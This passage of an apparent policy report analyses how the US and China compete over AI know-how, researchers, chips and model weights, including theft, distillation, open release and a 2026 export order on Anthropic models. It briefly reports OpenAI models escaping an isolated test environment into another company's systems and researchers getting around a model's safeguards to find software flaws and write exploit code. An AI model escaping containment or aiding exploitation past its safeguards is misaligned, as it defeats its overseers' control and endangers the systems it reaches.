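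Ru, Tang and colleagues estimated the effect of teaching in a 2026 working paper, summarised in the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. They followed scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors and then wrote their first paper with someone who had returned from abroad. The quality of the local scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent that year and 15 per cent after three years. The study covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The effect was weak or absent in the life sciences, so it could be quite different in AI.

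### Tacit knowledge and how it decays

Much of what a researcher teaches is tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice. Sociologists of science Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols and copied in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge cannot be stored or transferred effectively that way, so a newcomer usually has to work beside someone who has it.

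In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a nuclear bomb. According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

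Know-how may decay when nobody uses it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. If designers work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, half would retire within 15 years of a programme's closure and the last after 30. The last few departures would matter most, because nobody would then be left to teach a new generation. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse. American weapons laboratories have tried to prevent this erosion since they stopped nuclear testing, and Gusterson (2005) describes their attempts to train new scientists through simulated tests.

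Biological weapons provide a second body of evidence. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the success or failure of these programmes largely to how they were managed and how their work was organised. This applies to small programmes, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, as well as large ones. Her research included interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Because living organisms behave unpredictably, specialised experience is especially valuable, and general training in biology is a poor substitute. George Mason University (2024), introducing an interview with her, notes that even a thorough understanding of civilian uses does not easily become weapons expertise.

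Secrecy makes the problem worse, because scientists in a covert programme cannot freely learn from one another, which lowers g in the equation. By forcing a programme to hide, inspections and surveillance can slow it without seizing anything, although hiding also makes the programme harder to measure.

Know-how remains for a time after a programme closes. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* examined a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that the necessary skills lay in the accumulated experience of its former staff. Another government could hire them, so finding them civilian work is a form of prevention.

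### Evidence that know-how is easier to rebuild

In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They took less than three years, and experts judged the design credible. This Nth Country Experiment shows that some weapons knowledge is easier to recover than the idea of uninvention suggests. But the physicists never had to build the bomb, and Los Alamos had needed so many people because of the engineering.

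Later nuclear programmes raise a similar doubt. A question raised in Physics Today is where they found their staff if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet designers. If they trained their own, the lack of experienced foreigners at most delayed them.

The historical evidence also does not show how fast know-how is lost. No country has given up nuclear weapons, lost all its designers and then tried to build them again, so the idea that they could be uninvented remains a prediction. Failed biological weapons programmes show only that know-how was hard to acquire or share.

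AI research leaves a much fuller written record, since researchers publish papers, code and sometimes whole models. The knowledge missing from that record is mostly practical judgement, such as how to choose which experiments get scarce computing time or how to tell why a large training run has gone wrong. A country with many active laboratories, as China now has, can develop that judgement itself.

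### Where leading AI researchers train and work

The Paulson Institute, an American research institute, randomly sampled papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and traced the careers of their 675 authors. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed the 100 who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

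That is a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year. With a sample of only 100, the true share that moved to China could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per cent. The ten who moved also differ in importance. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups have adopted. In a headcount, he would be only one lost researcher, although he took with him the ability to build a leading company.

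Migration of AI researchers to the United States has changed more than departures from it. At NeurIPS 2019, 59 per cent of the sampled authors worked at American institutions and 11 per cent at Chinese ones. By 2022, the figures were 42 and 28 per cent, and nearly half of all the authors came from China. The Paulson Institute noted that more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China. American organisations still relied heavily on those who left. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the institute's finding that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

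DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models surprised many Western observers in early 2025, is an example of how much AI talent never leaves China. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart identified 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers and found career records for 271. Of these, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, and most of them were now in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, found that 63 per cent of those with American ties had spent only one year in the United States.

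The DeepSeek and NeurIPS figures seem to conflict because they sample different groups. The DeepSeek study covers a Chinese company's authors, so it mostly finds people who are in China and leaves out Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford. It cannot show what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States. It does show that DeepSeek would still have more than half of its known research staff if American training were cut off, though the 80 with American experience are on average its most cited.

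### Restrictions in both countries

The United States began tightening restrictions in 2018, when the State Department limited the length of visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. The chip rules of October 2022 also restricted know-how by barring American citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee restricts the flow of skilled workers into the United States, whatever country they come from.

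China has tried to limit movement in the other direction. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This makes it harder for American companies to recruit them or learn what they know, but it also limits their contact with colleagues abroad, which may slow their own learning.

The most studied measure is the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the American Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) counts 77 cases. Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. According to Physics World (*Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*), more than 20 cases involved scientists of Chinese descent, and most of those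 ended in acquittals or hung juries.

### Whether the China Initiative drove scientists away

The initiative may have aided Chinese recruitment by driving scientists to China. Xie, Lin and colleagues tested for this effect in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), using the institutional affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers. They looked for authors with Chinese surnames who had first published from the United States and later from another country. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that the annual departures they counted rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75 per cent increase after the initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

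The 75 per cent figure overstates the initiative's effect, because departures were already increasing. ICAS's *Coming Home* puts them at about 1,400 in 2015, which implies growth of about 9 per cent a year from 2010. At that rate, about 2,380 scientists would have left in 2021, only 240 fewer than actually did. If departures had instead kept rising by 100 a year, 2,000 would have left, about 620 fewer than actually did. Two-thirds of leavers went to China, so China gained between 160 and 420 more scientists that year than it would have if departures had followed these trends. Some of them may have left because of the pandemic or better offers in China.

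Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had considered leaving and 45 per cent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and many who had considered leaving may stay. But the fears were specific, and 67 per cent of those who did not feel safe cited government investigations.

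Flynn and colleagues account for existing trends by comparing changes among ethnically Chinese scientists with changes in control groups. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who enrolled became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 8 to 11 per cent less and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found a similar decline among life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China, after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations.

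Flynn and colleagues found that many of the effects began in 2016, two years before the initiative, and extended to people whom prosecutors were unlikely to target, such as scientists with no professional ties to China. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that a general sense of hostility drove people away more than any formal rule did. If so, ending one programme will not reverse the loss, and governments may struggle to adopt narrow restrictions without frightening a much larger group.

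Many of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying in China, so their choice reduced the flow of talent to the United States without directly adding to China's supply. Although the tensions measurably harmed American science, researchers in China did not become measurably less productive after they began citing American work less, at least up to 2019.

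The evidence that researchers were provoked into leaving is good for American science as a whole but weaker for AI. Life scientists made up more than a third of the departures in 2021, while the NeurIPS researchers mostly stayed. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had joined since 2018. Universities kept hiring, but a count of current professors doesn't show how many left. The clearer danger for AI is fewer incoming students.

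### Qian Xuesen

Fortune describes an earlier case in which scrutiny backfired. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, American officials withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties. They kept him in the United States for five years before letting him go to China, where he led missile development and trained many of the engineers who worked on it.

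His career illustrates how much one expert can contribute by moving to a country that has few others, if he can also teach. It does not show how many years he saved China, because the Soviet Union also supplied missiles and technical help. An AI researcher returning to China today would join thousands of others and probably make less difference.

### Restricting talent compared with attracting it

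When a country hires a researcher from a rival, it gains one and the rival loses one. If the country has 100 leading researchers and its rival has 50, the ratio is 2 to 1. Training five more at home raises the ratio to 2.1, while persuading five of the rival's researchers to retire raises it to about 2.2. Hiring those five instead raises it to about 2.3.

Student visas involve a similar calculation. Suppose the United States admits 100 Chinese doctoral students and a share s of them stay. China then gets at most 100(1 − s) American-trained researchers back. If the United States refuses all 100, and a share f of them train and work in China instead, China has 100f researchers trained at home. The refusal reduces China's stock only if one American-trained researcher is worth more than

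f/(1 − s)

home-trained ones.

| Share who would have stayed, s | All refused students remain in China | A third go to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | 6.7 |
| 83 per cent | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that more than 90 per cent of Chinese science and engineering doctorates from the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, and that the figure for recent graduates is about 83 per cent. At that rate, a general ban on Chinese students helps only if American training makes a person four to six times as valuable to China, counting what that person teaches others. The United States would also lose the roughly 83 of every 100 graduates who would have stayed.

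The case for restrictions strengthens quickly if more students plan to go home. In a recent survey described by ICAS, Chinese students in American science programmes were about evenly split between staying and returning. If they act on those plans, a ban would reduce China's stock of know-how if American training doubles a student's value, and possibly if it adds less. This calculation leaves out theft. Refusing a student who intends to pass secrets to a weapons laboratory can be worthwhile however many others stay, which supports screening individuals more than excluding a nationality.

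The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued in a March 2026 brief that restrictions weaken American research more than Chinese research because the American system depends on openness. The figures for doctoral students support this argument as long as most of them stay in the United States. But the country may be becoming less attractive to everyone. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found in *Before the Exodus?* that the share of young scientists likely to remain in the United States fell by 21 percentage points in six months.

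China's "Young Thousand Talents" programme mainly attracted good researchers who did not yet have their own laboratories, which suggests that governments can recruit such people most easily. *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, compares 399 scientists who accepted the programme's offers with 73 who refused. Of those who accepted, 14 per cent had held faculty jobs abroad, compared with 89 per cent of those who refused. The scientists who returned went on to publish 27 per cent more than similar scientists who had stayed overseas, and much of the advantage came from larger teams and better funding. The United States could compete for the same people with grants and secure jobs, without restricting anyone.

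Money alone may not keep the most senior researchers in the United States. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in the first eight months of 2026, although pay in Silicon Valley is often two or three times as high as at Chinese technology companies. In the article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries most about the tacit knowledge they take with them, such as which research questions are useful.

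### Whether automated research replaces researchers

All these policies lose value if AI systems can do the research themselves, but partial automation could at first make them more valuable. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work in almost no time and people must still do the remaining 20 per cent. The same team then finishes five times as many projects, and losing one researcher reduces output by five times as much as before. If two countries both reach this point, the one with more researchers keeps its full proportional advantage. The number of researchers stops mattering only when AI can also do the last 20 per cent, and computing power then determines how fast research proceeds.

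Some evidence suggests AI can already replace scarce expertise in particular tasks. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important part of the software for training its Gemini models by 23 per cent. It said the system cut this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic test to score each attempt, so it works best where people have already defined success precisely. It is harder to design such a test for choosing the question, the skill Lee fears losing.

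High salaries are evidence that companies still find good researchers scarce, but they don't show that automation has failed, because a tool that makes each researcher more productive can also raise what companies will pay. In biology, Ouagrham-Gormley argued in early 2024 that AI does not remove the barrier of tacit knowledge, because new tools create problems that require new expertise. Her argument is strongest for work that involves handling living organisms and weaker for AI research, most of which takes place on computers. AI systems have also improved greatly since she made it.

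A trained AI system also blurs the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Its skills come from practice and may be impossible to write down as instructions, yet anyone who obtains the system's file can copy them in full. Visa rules and travel bans cannot stop know-how from spreading in that form.

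## Model weights: theft, imitation and release

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they contain everything the model has learned. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and leaves the owner with the original, unlike an employer who hires away a researcher.

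The stock equation fits model weights badly because a second copy of a file gives an adversary no new ability, whereas doubling its chips doubles its computing power. A thief can also supply copies to any number of others at almost no cost and still keep the original. Files don't wear out, and no government can be sure it has found every copy, so the decay rate and the removal rate are both close to zero. It is therefore more useful to ask which adversaries have a copy than how many copies exist.

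Weights become obsolete, as chips do, but a stolen model remains just as dangerous to a target that hasn't improved its defences.

### The cost of the first theft

With no decay and no removal, the shadow price formula h/(r + d + e) reduces to h/r. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, this is 20h, where h is the yearly harm an adversary does with the model. For a chip with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it was 10h. If the government fears only losing its lead, and a stolen model loses half its competitive value every six months, the shadow price is about 0.7h.

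Stopping most attempts helps much less with model weights than with chips, because a single successful theft gives the adversary the whole model. Customs officers who stop nine shipments in ten leave the adversary with a tenth of the chips. Suppose an adversary makes ten independent attempts a year to steal a model, and the company has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the company has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of a theft is 10 per cent in one year and 26 per cent over three.

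Once an adversary has stolen a model's weights, guarding them more closely makes no difference to that adversary, though it may still keep them from others unless the thief shares them. Most of the value of security therefore comes before the first theft.

The figure of 20h also assumes that the adversary would never get the capability without the theft. Usually it could eventually find a substitute (another model good enough for its purpose). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a preprint on the release of dual-use models, assumes that substitutes arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Preventing the theft is then worth h/(r + λ), because it prevents only the harm done during the wait.

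| Average wait for a substitute | λ | Value of preventing the theft |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute ever arrives | 0 | 20h |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 6.7h |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.8h |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.5h |

Preventing a theft is worth less if the adversary could soon obtain a substitute, just as it would be if the stolen model decayed quickly. Even if the model never decayed, the first theft would be extremely damaging only if the adversary could not soon obtain a close rival.

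### Four routes to a substitute

Theft is the most direct route, but there is little public evidence about it. According to Commey, no one has yet measured how long a sophisticated adversary needs to get a substitute, whether by theft or another route. When a company sells access to a model over the internet, the weights stay on its servers, so the main dangers are intruders and dishonest employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger security once a model crosses certain capability thresholds, but we can't tell from the requirement how well that security would withstand a determined state.

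OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 several of its models escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, including inadequate isolation. The incident shows that a leading company misjudged how well it had isolated its own systems, although no thieves broke in.

The second route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It requires access to the running model but not to its weights, so others can copy much of what the model can do even if the company keeps the weights secure. The copy may be worse than the original. The company can also look for customers who collect outputs in bulk and close their accounts. Distillation seems to be common. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *AI #193* that the AI model Astra was the new favourite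 target of "massive fraudulent distillation".

An adversary can also develop its own model, which takes chips and researchers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models. Few states can therefore keep up with the leaders, although matching a fixed capability gets cheaper as methods improve.

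The fourth route is open release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The adversary then only has to wait until a developer publishes a good enough model.

Because any one route is enough, Commey adds their rates together. Suppose theft has a rate of 0.2 a year and the other routes total 0.75. The average wait is then 1/0.95 years, or just over a year, and perfect security against theft would lengthen it by only about three months. If the other routes total 0.05, the same improvement lengthens the wait from four years to 20. Protecting weights therefore delays adversaries most when the model is far ahead of anything else available.

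### How far open models trail closed ones

According to Commey, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models match the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had put the gap at six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. It has not published those earlier results model by model, and the newer evidence on long tasks comes from only a handful of simulated networks.

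Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 41 tasks based on recent flaws in one program | Most serious outcome in none | Most serious outcome in about 20 |
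| Average progress through a 32-step simulated corporate network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete runs through that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

The two sets of findings are consistent because models' abilities have been growing so fast. In another simulation, British officials found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. At that pace, going from 17 steps to 28.5 would take about five months, which is within AISI's range. The simulations differ, so this is only a rough check. Several open models already meet the needs of less demanding adversaries, but an adversary that needs the most advanced abilities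 may still find no substitute among them.

After a model's weights are published, only people with enough hardware can run it. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3 but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. A criminal group with ten AI chips could run the smaller gpt-oss but would struggle to run Kimi K3.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic could see how customers were using Claude, which allowed it to ban and report those who had used it in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The maker of an open-weight model cannot see how people use copies on their own machines, and users can remove the safeguards. More than 70 companies, including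 Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, nonetheless urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

### Who a restriction delays

Commey's model starts from the companies' argument. A spy agency can steal an AI model's weights, distil the model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital's security staff probably can't. Withholding an AI model may therefore delay the hospital longer than the agency.

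Commey divides users into three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who seek substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use what is easy to get; and defenders. Sophisticated adversaries get a substitute at rate λS and defenders at rate λD. In the baseline example, these rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so the average waits are about 12.6 and 17 months.

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each has the capability and discounts later years. If r is the discount rate, a group with substitution rate λ gets

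λ/[r(λ + r)]

discounted years of access under restriction. Immediate release would give everyone 1/r. Commey sets r at 0.35, so release gives each group 2.86 discounted years. Restriction leaves adversaries with 2.09 and defenders with 1.90, and thus costs defenders more access than it costs adversaries. The expression rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

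Faster substitution by adversaries doesn't by itself justify release. In the baseline, 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would lack a substitute after a year of restriction, so release would add more capability to defenders if the model is equally useful to both. But opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get the capability, and release would give them nearly the full benefit. Release also adds more capability to adversaries if defenders find substitutes sufficiently faster than they do. With a substitution rate of 0.2 for adversaries (λS) and 1.5 for defenders (λD), it adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year.

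Commey's assumption that each group finds substitutes independently fits theft and private development better than open release. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, adversaries and defenders with enough hardware could download the same file on the same day. If open models become the main substitutes, any difference between their delays will depend mostly on who has the chips, staff and permission to use the models.

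### When release does better than control

In a simpler version of the model, where harm grows in proportion to capability, Commey derives a threshold for release. Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Let G be the net gain from release to everyone else, after subtracting opportunistic misuse and any permanent loss. Control delays the adversaries' harm, which saves H × r/(λS + r), but gives up G. Release is therefore better when

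λS > r(H/G − 1).

Suppose H is 100, G is 25 and r is 0.35. The threshold is then 1.05, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within about 11 months on average. If G is 10, they would have to find one within about four months for release to be better. Control is always better if G is zero or negative, and release is always better if G exceeds H.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount rate. Commey's 35 per cent a year is far higher than the 4 or 5 per cent in most of the drug and terrorism models. At 5 per cent, with the same ratio of H to G, the threshold falls to 0.15, and release is better even if adversaries would need more than six years to find a substitute. A patient government gives a temporary delay less weight relative to gains that continue indefinitely. Permanent losses from release would also count in G.

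If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model no longer limits what that state can do. Control is then justified only if the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Commey calls this a defender-first window. It creates a real head start only if a defender puts protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete this work at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

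μ/(μ + λS) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)].

The first factor is the chance that the defender finishes before the adversary finds a substitute. The second is the chance that either happens before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λS = 4), and the window lasts a year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − exp(−4.5), or 0.989. The probability of success is therefore 0.11. Extending the window to two years hardly helps, because defenders would succeed only one time in nine even if the window never closed. Doubling the defenders' speed raises the probability to about 0.20.

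At Commey's baseline rates, defenders need less than five months and adversaries about a year, so a one-year window has a 0.70 probability of success. Depending on these rates, a year can help a great deal or hardly at all. The formula describes one representative defender, so it doesn't show how many vulnerable organisations would be protected.

### Baseline results and their limits

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller model, where a large advantage for adversaries does disproportionately more harm than a small one. The table gives each policy's social value in the baseline and the share of 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs in which it did best. A less negative value is better.

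| Policy | Baseline value | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation. Safeguards can be worthwhile because they deter some casual attackers, even though sophisticated users remove them.

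All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the shares are not probabilities. The shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3 per cent when they are wide. Within the main set of combinations, its share rises from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest. The share varies less with the adversaries' substitution rate, falling from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent in the fastest.

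The baseline also assumes that safeguarded release produces more than four times the yearly non-security benefits of controlled access, including privacy, competition and local control. If these benefits were the same under every policy, controlled access would be the best choice in the baseline under Commey's equations. Controlled access would also beat immediate safeguarded release if the assumed permanent loss from release rose from 0.38 to more than about 0.73, but the main set of combinations stops at 0.65. Disagreement over openness is therefore partly about how much people value its non-security benefits and partly about how bad an irreversible mistake could be.

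### The June 2026 directive

A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and in June 2026 an American government order led Anthropic to do so. It had just released two versions of its most powerful model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
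|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national's access; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations using Mythos 5, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

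According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Bloomberg (2026) reported that the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off Americans too, though its other models stayed available.

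The 26 June exemption left Fable 5 restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls four days later, but some of Anthropic's earlier partners still lacked access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and faster reports of misuse. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

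### Whether adversaries already had a substitute

The case for the order depends on which capability the government wanted to withhold. Anthropic tested the abilities described in the Amazon report and found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, adversaries already had a substitute for this use, and the order mainly took tools away from everyone else. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, although it named models that others could check.

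The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Kimi K3 later failed to reach the most serious outcome in any of 41 tasks, which also suggests that open models had not caught up with the best closed ones. A government could reasonably think Mythos was worth protecting even if Fable's reported behaviour was common.

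Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Another possible reason was distillation. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

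An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This resembles a defender-first window, except that the order initially cut off defenders too. The controls lasted 18 days, and at Commey's baseline rates a window that short would have about a 0.11 probability of success, because defenders need almost five months on average. The government might have worked faster on a few critical systems, but most organisations could have done little in that time.

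### Supporters and critics

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the order a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and needed no review by other departments.

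Members of Congress reacted cautiously. According to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026), Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, supported treating advanced cyber capabilities as a security issue but warned against disadvantaging American companies, allies and defenders. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that political appointees were making decisions that should rest on evidence and clear standards. A bipartisan group asked in a letter whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

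Some of the suspicion came from an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, questions whether remote access to a model counts as an export, an issue that later arose over rented chips. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible and thinks export law fits weights better than any other part of a model. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling only the weights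 would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. That is a good objection to controlling published weights, but the developer's servers are a chokepoint for hosted models. According to a press report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, officials worried earlier in 2026 about a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic revoked it. Revoking access stops further use and collection of outputs, but it can't recover outputs the customer has already saved.

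A government that is unsure of the danger has a reason to restrict access first, since it can restore access later but can't recall published weights. But users go without the models in the meantime, and other countries may respond by making themselves harder to cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable and Mythos without warning. They advise these countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge, among other measures. If the allies pay for better open models to protect themselves from the next American order, adversaries will be able to download those models too.

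## Building defences while attackers gain from AI

Controls on chips, researchers and model weights mostly delay an adversary, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders build in the meantime. Suppose attackers will get a dangerous capability in one year, and defences that would make it harmless take three years to build. If defenders start today, people face the danger for two years, and one more year of delay halves that. If defenders wait until the attackers have the capability, people face the danger for three years however long the delay lasted. An extra year of delay then only postpones the harm, which lowers its present value by about 5 per cent at a 5 per cent discount rate.

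*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adaptation" for this kind of hardening. It recommends adaptation as a complement to controls, which block beneficial uses and become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for building defences the "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

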